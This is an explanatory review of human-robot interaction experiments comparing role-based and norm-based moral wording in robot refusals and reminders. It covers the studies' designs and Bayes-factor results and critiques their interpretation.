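# Qin Zhu and Ruchen Wen's experiments on role-based and norm-based moral language in robots

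## What are role-based and norm-based messages, and why compare them?

Researchers in human-robot interaction study moral language, including what a robot should say when a person asks it to do something wrong. From 2019, a group that formed at the Colorado School of Mines compared two kinds of response. A norm-based message cites a moral rule, as in "cheating is wrong". A role-based message appeals to what someone who fills a social role well would do, as in "a good instructor wouldn't do that". The group took the idea of role-based messages from Confucian ethics and expected them to make people think harder about their own conduct.

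Qin Zhu contributed the philosophical expertise, and Zhu's Virginia Tech faculty page, *Qin Zhu, Ph.D*, lists doctorates in both engineering education and the philosophy of science and technology. Tom Williams, a computer scientist who also trained in cognitive science, runs the MIRRORLab at Mines and works on how robots understand and produce language. Ruchen Wen worked on the experiments as Williams's doctoral student. For the dissertation that followed, Wen (2023) built a model of robot reasoning that takes roles into account. Boyoung Kim and Elizabeth Phillips, psychologists at George Mason University, joined for later experiments.

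### The worry behind the work

People tend to treat a talking robot as a moral agent, expecting it to follow human rules and blaming it when it doesn't. A robot might therefore also change how people see those rules, as a colleague can by shrugging off a small theft.

Ryan Blake Jackson and Williams tested this in 2019, without Zhu, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*. When a command is ambiguous, robot software typically asks for clarification before it checks whether the command is acceptable. Jackson and Williams showed 58 online participants a video of a person talking to Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a room with two computers. For half of the participants, the person asked Pepper to inspect the computer, and for the other half, to knock it over. In both versions, Pepper asked whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right.

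Before and after the exchange, participants rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer. Beforehand, they thought it plainly wrong, with an average rating near 2. Those who watched the knocking-over exchange then moved towards "permissible" by about one standard deviation more than those who watched the inspection exchange, a large effect. They did so even though Pepper had only asked which computer and had not agreed to anything.

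Jackson and Williams concede that the human's request alone might have caused the shift, since no group heard the request without the robot's question. It is therefore safer to say that the exchange weakened the norm than that the robot did. They also measured only opinions, and only immediately after the exchange. Still, a robot has to say something when it receives a bad command, and if careless wording can weaken a norm, careful wording might strengthen one.

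### Two theories and two replies

In deontological ethics, an act is right or wrong depending on whether it follows duties or rules, whatever its consequences. In Immanuel Kant's version, the best known, some rules bind everyone in every situation. Most earlier work on moral robots used this approach, partly for convenience. In Rusch's university news article *Improving the human-robot relationship, one successful conversation at a time*, Williams explained that computer scientists can easily program a list of norms that a robot should never violate.

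In *Confucian Robot Ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) thought this was not enough. They shared the philosopher Shannon Vallor's complaint that fixed rules work badly in the varied and constantly changing situations that new technology creates. They also wanted to shift attention from defining what is good, as rule-based theories try to do, to how a person becomes good, which Confucian thinkers care more about.

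In *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) set out the version of Confucianism they use, Confucian role ethics. The philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont developed this recent reading. On this view, a person is the sum of the roles they live with other people, such as daughter, friend or doctor. A role describes a relationship and also prescribes conduct within it, so calling someone a father already implies expectations of him. Zhu, Williams and Wen also draw on A. T. Nuyen, another philosopher who reads Confucian ethics as role-based and who holds that roles help to make a person who they are. Virtue comes from living one's roles well. A father learns to be a good father from dealing with his daughter, and hardly at all from books. He observes how others behave, reflects on it, and practises. A robot's words might prompt that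 reflection.

Other scholars read the same classical texts as virtue ethics, care ethics, or even deontology, so "Confucian" in these experiments refers to one of several interpretations of them.

*Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each kind of message, in reply to someone who asks for help with cheating. Both replies begin with "I cannot help you cheat". The norm-based reply continues "because cheating is wrong", and the role-based reply continues "because I am your classmate and a good classmate should not do that".

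The example is flawed because its role-based reply contains the word "cheat", which tells the listener what is wrong, although Wen and colleagues describe the reply as making no direct reference to the norm. The group worded the refusals it played to participants in its first experiment more carefully. *Towards A Role Ethics Approach to Command Rejection*, a 2019 workshop paper by Wen, Jackson and colleagues, describes that experiment, in which the role-based robot called the act only "that". The group's prediction about reflection depends on this neutral wording.

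A role-based message can also refer to either the robot's role or the person's. In the examples Williams gave Rusch, the robot can say that it would not be a good instructor if it gave a hint, or that the student is not being a good student by asking for one.

### From a role to reflection

The workshop paper was the first to explain why the difference in wording should matter. Suppose a person tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot answers that Sean is its friend and a good friend wouldn't do that. The robot has not named the rule against punching people, so the listener has to work out the reason for the refusal. They may ask why a good friend would hold back, or whether they would punch their own friends or their friends would punch them. This is moral reflection, which means thinking deliberately about the message and one's own conduct. People who have worked out a reason for themselves,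 in terms of the roles they live every day, might then apply it in later situations. This is why role-based wording was expected to produce a slower but more lasting change.

A norm-based message should work more directly. When the robot names the violation, the listener should sense a threat of sanction and react emotionally at once. Wen, Kim and colleagues therefore expected norm-based messages to do better in brief encounters, such as their four online experiments, and role-based messages over long periods.

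In the workshop paper, the researchers hypothesized only that role-based language would produce more mindfulness and self-reflection. When the first experiment pointed the other way, they added the idea that role-based replies might have a weaker immediate effect and a stronger long-term one. This may well be right, but they proposed it to explain a disappointing result, so it needs its own test. The idea that norm-based language stirs quick emotion comes partly from research that compared deontological language with language about consequences. The group assumed that a comparison with role-based language would come out the same way.

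The reasoning also has gaps. Cheating is such a familiar offence that the listener may instantly supply the rule missing from the role-based reply, without reflecting. He may also supply the wrong rule. Many students believe that a good classmate shares answers, and the role-based reply doesn't correct them.

### The argument for rebukes

A robot's objection, whether norm-based or role-based, can be mild or harsh. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argued that a morally competent robot must sometimes rebuke people and openly blame them, even when this is impolite.

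Zhu and colleagues base their argument on friendship in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. There, a good friend has a duty to tell you when you are going wrong, and a friend who merely pleases you deprives you of a chance to improve. They hold that a robot working with someone as a true teammate has a similar role, and so shares responsibility for that person's moral growth. When that growth conflicts with good manners, the robot sometimes has to be less polite.

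They expected two benefits. One is reciprocity, the habit of not doing to others what you would not want done to you. The other is what the Confucian philosopher Mencius called the heart of shame, an inborn tendency that can grow into righteousness. The robot should speak when it hears the bad request, because Confucius saw little use in blaming people for what is already done. In the long run, people should learn to blame themselves without the robot's help.

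It is unclear how well this carries over to robots. The evidence on persuasion that Zhu and colleagues cite is mixed. Blunt language works better on people who already agree that an issue is important, while polite language works better on those who still need convincing. Someone who has just proposed a theft may well be in the second group. Two reviewers of the paper also raised the issue of rank, since a son's rebuke may have no effect on his father. Zhu and colleagues reply that robots seldom play the role of a son. That is true, but robots do play subordinate roles, and *Confucian Robot Ethics*, an earlier work by the same group, lists owner and owned among the basic relationships between people and robots. A household robot therefore seems badly placed to rebuke its owner.

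There is also a tension with the group's earlier thinking. In the same 2019 paper, Zhu and colleagues suggested that a question, such as "Would you be a good friend if you did that?", might encourage more self-reflection and a rebuke might provoke more emotion. If so, a designer who wants reflection should often prefer the question.

### Are role-based messages free of norms?

Wording is only one of the places where a designer can use Confucian ethics. Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, distinguished three: how a robot reasons, what it says and how it acts. (The bull that the matador faces is text that language models produce by imitation, with no regard for its truth.)

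For reasoning, a designer gives the robot a record of who stands in what relation to whom. Of the five classical Confucian relationships only friendship clearly suits robots, so Williams and colleagues proposed a new set: supervisor and subordinate, owner and owned, adept and novice, teammate and teammate, friend and friend. They then wrote a norm as

R ∧ C ⇒ A

where R is a set of people in their roles, C is a set of circumstances and A is the action that suits them. If X is a police officer and Y a driver, and if X is on duty and Y is speeding, then X can issue Y a ticket.

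A robot can use roles in speech by citing them aloud. Asked to fetch a wallet that someone has left on a desk, it can give a norm-based answer, that stealing is wrong, or a role-based one, that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and a good friend would not take it. A robot that only checks a list of prohibitions could also give the role-based answer, but it would be less transparent because it would be citing a reason it had not used. When applying roles to a robot's actions, the designer ignores its inner workings and asks whether its behaviour helps people to improve themselves. The experiments on refusals and reminders concern speech. The researchers scripted the robot's lines, and no robot reasoned about roles.

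The difficulty, as the formula shows, is that a role-based norm is still a norm, with the role among its conditions. "A good classmate should not do that" is a rule about classmates, and a listener who reflects on it successfully will reach a rule much like "classmates must not help each other cheat".

Wen and colleagues accept that norms remain integral to morality even in a role-based framework. Norms determine what is appropriate for a role, and a person's roles determine which norms apply. They call a rule of this sort a role-grounded norm. But they argue that roles and norms are still distinct concepts, and that a speaker can emphasise either one even when the same judgement rests on both.

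That is a fair answer, but it limits the experiments to comparing two ways of phrasing a shared moral judgement, rather than comparing Kant's ethics with Confucius's.

Zhu, Williams and Wen report in their 2021 paper Daniel Bell's argument that roles can limit what a person ought to do but cannot settle it. The duties of a role change over time and a person's roles conflict, so some standard outside the roles has to decide. Kathleen Higgins worries that strong demands to conform to roles can oppress people who live theirs in unusual ways. Defenders of Ames and Rosemont reply that nobody should derive duties from a role in the abstract, and that people learn what a role requires through their particular dealings with each other. That may work for a family, but a robot that speaks one sentence to a stranger has no such history to draw on, so the moral content of "a good classmate" has to come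 from the word "good".

### How to read a Bayes factor

The group reports most of its results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses, usually that there is an effect and that there is none, by how probable each makes the data:

BF = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

Wen and colleagues give the example of a Bayes factor of 7, which means that the data are seven times more probable if the effect exists than if it does not. A reader who began at even odds should now put the odds at 7 to 1, or about 88%, but one who began at 1 to 10 should still think the effect somewhat less likely than not. By the convention the group follows, a value above 3 is moderate evidence for an effect, above 10 is strong, and above 100 is extreme. A value below 1/3 is moderate evidence that there is no effect, which a conventional significance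 test cannot provide. Values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive, and the researchers may then collect more data.

Jackson and Williams found a Bayes factor of 309.6 for the weakening of the norm against knocking over computers. This is extreme evidence that the two groups of viewers differed, but it does not rule out that the human's request caused the entire difference.

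## Do people respond better to a refusal that cites a role?

In the group's first experiment, people judged a robot that cited its role to be better at its job. But a robot that cited a rule made them more mindful, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Citing a role rather than a rule made no visible difference to trust, likeability or moral judgement.

### A robot instructor refuses to help with cheating

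For the 2019 workshop paper, Wen and colleagues recruited 128 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants watched videos in which a student asked a robot instructor for help that would amount to cheating. The robot answered with a question, a refusal or a rebuke. Each reply had a norm-based and a role-based version, and each participant heard one of the six.

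In the norm-based refusal, the robot said, "That would be cheating and cheating is wrong. I won't tell you." In the role-based refusal, it said, "A good instructor wouldn't do that. I won't tell you." The rebukes differed more than the refusals did. In the norm-based rebuke, the robot accused the student of trying to cheat, and in the role-based rebuke, of trying to make it a bad instructor. The role-based rebuke is an odd fit for Confucian ethics, because the robot complains about its own standing rather than the student's character.

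The researchers made three predictions besides the one about mindfulness and self-reflection. They expected the role-based robot to seem better at its role, since a speaker who mentions its role seems aware of it. They also expected it to do at least as well as the norm-based robot on trust and likeability, and at least as well at conveying its moral reasoning and making the request seem less acceptable.

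The results fitted these three predictions. Trust rose after both kinds of reply, and neither trust nor likeability differed between them. After hearing the robot, participants thought it less permissible for the robot to comply, and they also thought the robot considered complying less permissible. Both shifts were about the same size whether the robot cited a rule or a role.

It is hard to say how strong this evidence of equality is. Wen and colleagues used Bayesian tests but did not report the Bayes factors, so readers cannot tell whether the data favoured "no difference" or were inconclusive. Only about 21 people heard each of the six replies. A sample that small may be too noisy to reveal a gap, which makes it easy to satisfy a prediction that one robot will do "at least as well" as another.

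The researchers warn against generalising from the advantage in role performance because they had no control group, such as people who heard the robot refuse without giving a reason. People may also have rated the role-based robot higher simply because it had given them the criteria for judging it. It had just told them what a good instructor does and then done it, while the norm-based robot never mentioned instructors.

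### Why did the rule make people more mindful?

Both kinds of reply increased mindfulness, but the norm-based replies increased it more. Wen and colleagues offer several explanations.

One explanation, which isn't very convincing, is that Americans are more used to moral rules than to role ethics and so found it harder to engage with the role-based robot. But people can understand "A good friend wouldn't do that" without knowing Confucian ethics. If participants had struggled to engage with the role-based robot, they should also have trusted it less and understood its reasoning less well, and they did neither. The researchers planned to repeat the comparison in other cultures, which would test the explanation properly.

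A better explanation is that the questionnaire did not measure moral reasoning. The researchers used six items from the State Mindfulness Scale, whose creators divide mindfulness into awareness, sensitivity to what one perceives, deliberate attention to the present moment, closeness to one's experience, and curiosity. None of these is the same as working out why an act is wrong or whether one would do it. Someone who had a strong emotional reaction to the word "cheating" could score highly without reflecting at all. Wen and colleagues suggest that this happened, although they did not measure emotion.

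If they are right, the experiment did not test their main idea, so its result is not evidence for or against the prediction that role-based language prompts reflection. The group tested reflection more directly in later work on reminders.

The researchers also point out that participants saw a single exchange on a screen. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of role-based language that develops slowly, but that doesn't explain why the norm-based replies did better in the exchange participants saw.

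Two features of the design may matter as much as anything on the researchers' list. The norm-based refusal contained more moral information, since the robot named the offence and called it wrong, while the role-based robot did neither. The role also belonged to the robot, and a viewer who is neither an instructor nor a student has little reason to examine their own conduct after hearing what good instructors do.

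### A robot that works out its own reasons

Three years after the experiment with scripted refusals, Wen, Han and Williams built software that checks whether a request breaks a role-grounded norm and, if so, writes the refusal. They described it in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*. Zhu was not an author, but Wen's *Curriculum Vitae* lists Zhu on the committee for the dissertation that included this work.

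The software stores each norm in an extended version of the group's 2020 formula:

C ∧ Rel(x, y, role of x, role of y) ⇒ D(action)

As before, C stands for the circumstances. Rel gives the relationship between two parties and the role of each. The main addition is D, a label that marks the action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. With F for "forbidden", the rule that a teacher should not give a student answers during an exam becomes:

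y is taking an exam ∧ Rel(x, y, Teacher, Student) ⇒ F(x gives y the answer)

Suppose a student, Jesse, asks Nao, a small humanoid robot, for the answer to question 7. Nao has a list of norms and a list of facts. The facts include that Jesse is taking an exam and that Nao is Jesse's teacher. The algorithm searches the norms for any labelled F that concern the requested action. It then fills in the names and checks whether the norm's context and relationship are both among the facts. Both are, so the algorithm returns the norm and Nao refuses. If no norm passed every check, the algorithm would return an empty set and Nao would have no ground for refusing.

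Because the norm has separate parts, the software can build four kinds of explanation from it:

- An action explanation gives no reason: "I cannot give you the answer."
- A contextual explanation adds that Jesse is taking an exam and that the robot should not give answers during one.
- A role explanation adds that Jesse is the robot's student and that a good teacher should not give their student answers.
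- A contextual role explanation includes both the exam and the roles.

None of these is a norm-based message like the earlier "cheating is wrong". The contextual explanation comes closest, but in it the robot says what it should not do in a particular situation and makes no general moral claim. The study therefore compares different parts of one role-grounded norm, and is only loosely a second comparison of role-based and norm-based language.

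### Which reason helps which robot?

Wen and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited through Prolific, another site for paid online tasks. They filmed four scenes, each with a robot in a different role, and made four versions of each scene, one for each kind of explanation. Each participant watched four videos, seeing each scene and each kind of explanation once, so about 30 people saw each video. After each video, participants rated how reliable, capable, ethical and sincere the robot was, how intelligent it seemed, and how well they understood its decisions.

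All three explanations that contained a reason scored higher than the bare refusal on reliability, capability, ethicality, understanding and intelligence. For ethicality, the Bayes factor for an effect of explanation type was about 5,180. The benefit was less clear only for sincerity, where just the fullest explanation scored higher than the bare refusal.

A later experiment supports this. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. Participants then picked the refusal they preferred instead of rating each one. Of 291 choices, 132 went to a moral reason alone, 126 to a moral reason combined with the robot's physical inability to do the job, 20 to the bare refusal and 13 to inability alone. The experiment did not include a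 role-based reason, so it supports giving a moral reason but not any particular kind.

In the study by Wen, Han and Williams, the most useful reason depended on the scene.

| Robot's role | Request | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell Riley, the robot's supervisor, to take out the trash | Citing the role helped, but citing only the workplace did not |
| Teacher | Give a student the answer to an exam question | Citing the exam helped, but citing only the role did little |
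| Teammate | Bring over Sam's toolbox while Sam is using it | Either reason helped, about equally |
| Friend | Keep a meeting secret from Alex | Either reason made the robot easier to understand but had no other clear effect |

On reliability, the role explanation beat the contextual one for the subordinate (Bayes factor 205.5), while the contextual explanation beat the role one for the teacher (Bayes factor 32.7). But on ethicality, the rating closest to the moral question, Wen and colleagues found no sign that the best explanation depended on the robot's role.

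Wen and colleagues considered but rejected the possibility that the pattern depends on rank, with people accepting a subordinate who defers to a supervisor but disliking a teacher who pulls rank on a student. They rejected it because participants were content with the teacher's combined explanation, which cites the role just as openly.

They found more mundane causes in the scenes themselves. In the office scene, "I'm in the workplace" doesn't explain the refusal to a listener who doesn't know that Riley is the robot's supervisor. Hiding important information from a friend is obviously questionable, so a refusal without a reason may be enough. But fetching a toolbox seems harmless until the robot explains that Sam needs it.

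On this reading, a reason helps when it gives listeners a fact they didn't know that makes the request wrong. In the office, that fact is a person's role, and in the exam room, it is that an exam is taking place. This finding is useful, but it is about information and gives no special support to role ethics. It also depends on participants knowing nothing about the characters beforehand, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. A real colleague of Riley's would already know who the supervisor is and might gain little from hearing it.

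### The trouble with "I am your teacher"

Wen and colleagues offer another explanation for the teacher's poor results, one that matters for role-based messages generally. They draw on Danks, who argues that trusting someone appropriately means judging what they would do in other circumstances. When a robot says it can't give you answers because it is your teacher, it suggests that a robot that wasn't your teacher could. But it may be wrong for anyone to give answers to a student in an exam.

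They give the example of a robot that someone asks to steal an object. The robot refuses because the trip would be noisy during quiet hours. That reason may be true, but the listener could conclude that stealing is fine at another time of day.

Role-based wording does have this weakness, and so does the 2019 refusal. "A good instructor wouldn't do that" leaves open whether a good classmate would. It is less clear that the weakness caused the low ratings, because nobody asked participants what they thought a robot in another role would do. The combined explanation also contains the role, and people liked it. Wen and colleagues used that same fact to dismiss the explanation about rank. A simpler possible cause is that "a good teacher should not give their student answers" is untrue as stated, since teachers often give answers and the robot didn't mention the exam.

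Norm-based wording can have the opposite problem of being too general. "Giving Riley orders is wrong" would be false, because Riley's own boss may give them. A robot could choose between the two wordings by checking whether the act would still be wrong without the role. If so, it should state the general rule, and if not, it should cite the role. Wen and colleagues recommend that future robots do this kind of counterfactual reasoning before they speak, but they did not build it into their system. By this test, cheating was a poor choice of offence for the first experiment, because it is wrong for nearly everyone and citing a role adds little.

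### Is a role-based refusal more polite?

A refusal can be well reasoned and still give offence. Linguists who study politeness use "face" to mean the self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of you and of what you want. Negative face is the wish to act freely, without others imposing on you. A remark that damages either is a face threat. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) explain in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that a moral refusal can damage both, because the robot disapproves of what the person wants and also gets in the way of it.

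Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested whether the face threat of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. Their 58 participants watched a Pepper robot teach two students the board game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either for a hint or to check whether the absent student's wallet had money in it. Pepper replied either with a mild question, such as whether the student was sure about asking this, or with a rebuke that called the request wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

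Participants found the rebuke far too harsh for the hint (Bayes factor nearly 89,000). This was also the only combination that clearly made Pepper less likeable. For the wallet, participants leaned towards finding the mild question not harsh enough, but the evidence was inconclusive by the usual convention (Bayes factor 2.7). The question did make Pepper seem too polite in that case. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot that is unsure how to respond should err on the gentle side, which is a reason for caution about the group's 2020 argument for rebukes.

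The wording had no meaningful effect on how permissible participants thought it would be for Pepper to comply. Tact therefore does not seem to have reduced moral clarity, at least when both replies signalled disapproval.

Later studies used a wider range of wordings. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, had 31 people at a university make four improper requests to a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face. The requests ranged from getting at a teammate's payment code to playing a harmless prank. In 2026, Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, repeated the study online with 200 people. The robot had four replies:

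- a blunt one, in which it called the request absolutely wrong and unacceptable
- a chummy, passive-aggressive one that began "Hey friend"
- a formal one, in which it apologised and said it had a duty to remind the person that "on this team, we don't ask such things"
- a vague one, in which it only expressed surprise

The 200 participants rated the formal reply 2.25 and the blunt one 3.83 on a scale from 1 (extremely polite) to 7 (extremely harsh), with the chummy and vague replies in between. They also found the formal reply the most appropriate. The formal and blunt replies scored equally well on effectiveness, and higher than the other two.

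Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", meaning that a robot should adjust its harshness to the offence but use only direct language. They recommend bluntness about offences with material consequences and formality about social ones. The 2026 results clearly support direct language. They give less support to switching between the two direct replies, because the formal one did well whatever the request. However, participants rated the blunt one as the best match for the seriousness of the requests overall.

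None of these studies compared how polite people find role-based and norm-based refusals. In the 2019 cheating experiment, Wen and colleagues measured likeability but not politeness. Participants in the 2022 study rated trust, understanding and intelligence. Hanson and colleagues asked only which refusal people preferred. None of the replies in *Tact in Noncompliance* cited a role.

The formal reply in the two Mott studies is the closest thing to evidence. It resembles a role-based message because it mentions duty and "this team", although the robot never said what a good teammate would do. The blunt reply resembles a norm-based message. But in the formal reply the robot also apologized and avoided direct criticism, either of which could explain why people found it polite.

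The theory of face gives some reason to expect that a refusal's politeness depends on whose role the robot cites. Briggs and colleagues contrast a robot that says it would be a bad robot if it complied with one that calls the speaker a bad person for asking. They note that the second response directs more blame at the speaker. Similarly, "A good instructor wouldn't do that" is about the robot and leaves the student's self-image mostly alone. "You are not being a good student" is just as role-based, but it directly attacks the student's self-image and could easily offend more than "cheating is wrong".

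The robot's status may also matter. Briggs and colleagues expect a strongly worded refusal to work less well on someone who outranks the robot. In the 2026 study, 16 participants brought up, unprompted, whether the robot's organisation gave it power over the people it worked with. A robot that cites its role raises the same question, because "I am your instructor" is partly a claim to authority, which some listeners may not accept from a machine.

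## Do role-based reminders make people do their job better?

In the refusal experiments, people mostly watched a robot talk to somebody else and then gave their opinions of it. The group next measured what people do after a robot reminds them of their own duty. In four online experiments, a role-based reminder made people more accurate once and improved their attitude to the work once. Otherwise, reminders had no clear effect, whether they cited a role or a rule. In a follow-up, people did better if they first had to write about what the robot had said, and the kind of reminder made no difference.

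### Counting words for a robot

Wen, Kim and colleagues first reported the four experiments briefly in *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (2021), and Wen and colleagues described them in full in a 2023 journal article. The participants were 316 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The robot reminded them of the role-grounded norm that people who accept pay for a task should do it attentively. The researchers chose this norm because crowdworkers in their earlier studies had written that they took their jobs seriously.

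Participants had to count every "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from an 1847 book about trades, one on hatters and one on coopers. A Nao robot introduced the study on video as its experimenter, then stayed in the corner of the screen, silently looking around. After the first passage, it thanked the participants. For a control group, that was all. The other participants also heard a reminder:

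- In the norm-based reminder, the robot said "you are obligated to provide high quality data if you are to accept payment".
- In the role-based reminder, it told participants that they were paid research participants and that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data".

Both reminders ended with an instruction to find all the articles in the text.

Unlike in the 2019 refusals, the robot now refers to the listener's role, which gives people a better reason to think about their own conduct. It also now states what a good participant does, so the listener doesn't have to work out the rule. The experiments therefore test the effect of emphasising a role, but not the effect of leaving the rule unsaid.

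The reminders also differ in ways that have little to do with ethical theory. The role-based one gives the work a purpose, helping researchers, while the norm-based one ties the duty to payment, which a nervous crowdworker could take as a threat to withhold pay.

### Why there were four experiments

The researchers wrote a 21-item questionnaire to find out whether the reminders changed people's beliefs as well as their work. It was based on the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, in which what people do depends largely on what they intend to do, their attitude to doing it, what they think others expect, and how much control they think they have.

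The analysis used four scores from the questionnaire. The direct attitude score measured how good and how pleasant people thought it would be to do a paid job as well as they could. The indirect attitude score was based on the likely results, such as satisfaction, approval or spending too much time, and how good or bad people thought those results would be. The other two scores measured how strongly people thought others expected such work, and whether they intended to do it in future.

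A questionnaire like this is meant to help explain people's behaviour, but answering it can also change that behaviour. Someone who has just answered 21 questions about doing a job well may do the next job better, with or without a robot. So the researchers ran four versions of the study, with the questionnaire at different points.

| Experiment | Participants | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Questionnaire, first passage, reminder, questionnaire, second passage |
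| 2 | 48 | Questionnaire, first passage, reminder, second passage, questionnaire |
| 3 | 108 | First passage, reminder, second passage, questionnaire |
| 4 | 105 | First passage, reminder, questionnaire, second passage |

They predicted that both reminders would beat no reminder on accuracy, time spent, attitudes, perceived expectations and intentions. Because the sessions were short, they also predicted that the norm-based reminder would do best on all of these measures.

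### One clear result in sixteen

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each person's counts with the correct ones. They then subtracted the errors on the first passage from the errors on the second, so a negative number means the person improved.

| Experiment | No reminder | Norm-based | Role-based | Bayes factor for any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −1.47 | 0.49 |
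| 2 | −6.06 | 0.25 | −5.31 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.89 | −0.34 | −0.76 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.61 | −4.34 | 15.1 |

(The manuscript's table lacks the minus sign for the norm-based group in Experiment 1, but its text reports that this group made fewer errors.)

In Experiment 4, the role-based reminder worked better than either no reminder (Bayes factor 17.6) or the norm-based reminder (7.8), by roughly 0.7 standard deviations in each case. How much this matters in practice is hard to say, because the researchers reported only the changes in errors and not how many errors people made to begin with.

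People didn't improve by working more slowly. All three groups in Experiment 4 finished the second passage about a minute and a half faster than the first, and the Bayes factor of 0.09 is strong evidence that the reminders didn't affect this speedup. People who heard the role-based reminder may have improved by concentrating harder.

The other positive result was in Experiment 2, where direct attitudes improved by 2.06 points after the role-based reminder but fell by 6.47 points with no reminder and by 7.28 after the norm-based one. Most of the gap comes from the other two groups liking the work less by the end. The Bayes factor of 3.08 is barely moderate evidence. It would raise a reader's confidence that the reminders had some effect on attitudes from 50% to about 75%.

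The accepted manuscript seems to have swapped the attitude rows between its tables for the two experiments. These attitude figures appear in its table for Experiment 1, while the table for Experiment 2 shows attitudes getting worse after the role-based reminder. Recalculating the Bayes factors from the printed means and standard deviations gives about 3.09 for the row labelled Experiment 1 and 0.48 for the row labelled Experiment 2, which match the values the text gives for Experiments 2 and 1, respectively. The 2021 paper also places the attitude result in Experiment 2.

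The four experiments included sixteen main tests, covering accuracy and time in each experiment and four questionnaire scores in each of the first two. Apart from the two positive results, eight tests gave at least moderate evidence of no effect and six were inconclusive. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that with so many tests, some of their findings may be false positives.

They also describe the results as partial support for their predictions about accuracy and attitudes. This is generous, because they had predicted that norm-based reminders would do best, and in both positive results the norm-based reminder did no better than giving no reminder.

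The researchers recruited 367 people and excluded 51, including some who had finished the tasks in under 45 seconds or given wildly wrong counts. Online researchers do this routinely, but here it may have affected all of these numbers, because it removed some of the inattentive workers whom a reminder to pay attention is meant for.

### Did reflection and practice make the difference?

Wen and colleagues explain the two positive results by the Confucian idea that people become good through reflection and practice.

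The researchers suggest that the questionnaire in Experiment 4 gave people a chance to reflect. Those who had just heard that they were paid research participants then answered a series of questions about doing a paid job, which may have made them think about their role just before the second passage. In Experiment 2, people went straight from the reminder to the second passage, so they practised the role before answering questions about their attitudes. This may have strengthened their commitment to the role.

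The researchers came up with this account after seeing the results. Each half of it is based on a single experiment, so it matters how well the account fits the other three experiments.

Experiment 3 fits the first half, since people had no questionnaire between the reminder and the second passage, and the role-based reminder didn't improve accuracy. The fairest test of the questionnaire's effect would directly compare the role-based groups in Experiments 3 and 4. Their errors changed by −0.76 and −4.34, a difference of about half a standard deviation, but the researchers don't report testing it.

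In Experiment 1, people also heard the reminder, filled in the questionnaire and then counted, but the reminders had no clear effect on their errors. Wen and colleagues suggest that these people had little room to improve. They had already filled in the questionnaire before the first passage, which may have made them careful from the start.

In Experiment 4, the control group filled in the questionnaire between the two passages and got no more accurate. This suggests that the questionnaire doesn't improve accuracy by itself, so it is unlikely to have used up the room for improvement in Experiment 1.

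A more likely explanation is that Experiment 1 was too small, with only 18 or 19 people in each group. Its Bayes factor of 0.49 is inconclusive. Errors fell after the role-based reminder and rose in the control group, but they fell almost as much after the norm-based reminder. These results are at most a hint that either reminder helps a little.

Experiment 3 could also have tested the idea about practice better. People in it also practised before they filled in the questionnaire, and there were more than twice as many of them as in Experiment 2. The researchers left the questionnaire answers out of the analysis because there was no earlier questionnaire to compare them with. But they had assigned people to the reminders at random, so they could have compared the groups' attitudes at the end. If the role-based group had again been more positive, the attitude result would be much more convincing.

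### A pause to write

In *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, Wen, Kim and colleagues recognised that the idea about reflection needed its own experiment, because the questionnaire had not been designed to make people reflect. Its wording may also have favoured reflection about roles, which would explain why only the role-based group benefited.

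They recruited 119 people through Prolific and kept the counting task and the two reminders. Half went straight from the reminder to the second passage. The other half first did a two-stage written exercise, in which they gave their thoughts on what the robot had said, then rated how convincing it was and explained why. Each stage lasted at least three minutes and required at least 300 characters.

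The researchers predicted that the exercise would improve accuracy, and that it would do so more after the role-based reminder. The exercise did improve accuracy. People who did it made 3.64 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, while the others made only 0.24 fewer (Bayes factor 34.8). But there was moderate evidence that the type of reminder made no difference (Bayes factor 0.19) and that the exercise helped about equally after both (Bayes factor 0.26).

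Wen and colleagues call this a successful conceptual replication, meaning that they confirmed the earlier idea with a different method. They did confirm that a pause for reflection helps, but they didn't replicate the advantage for role-based language, which was the striking part of Experiment 4. That advantage disappeared when people reflected on the robot's own words instead of a questionnaire about paid work. The simplest explanation for both results is that the role-based reminder did well in Experiment 4 because it happened to match the questionnaire.

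### Was it reflection or just a break?

It is less clear that moral reflection caused the improvement. The group that wrote spent at least six minutes away from counting, while the comparison group had no other task during that time. This break may have been enough to restore people's concentration after a tedious job. The exercise also made people think about an instruction to find all the articles, so they may just have remembered it better. Having to write 300 characters on whether a robot was convincing may also have made them expect the researcher to check their answers.

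Two more groups would have helped separate these explanations. One could have spent six minutes writing about something unrelated, and the other could have reflected on a message with no moral content. Without them, the experiment shows that the reminder and the exercise together worked better than the reminder alone, but not which part of the exercise caused the difference.

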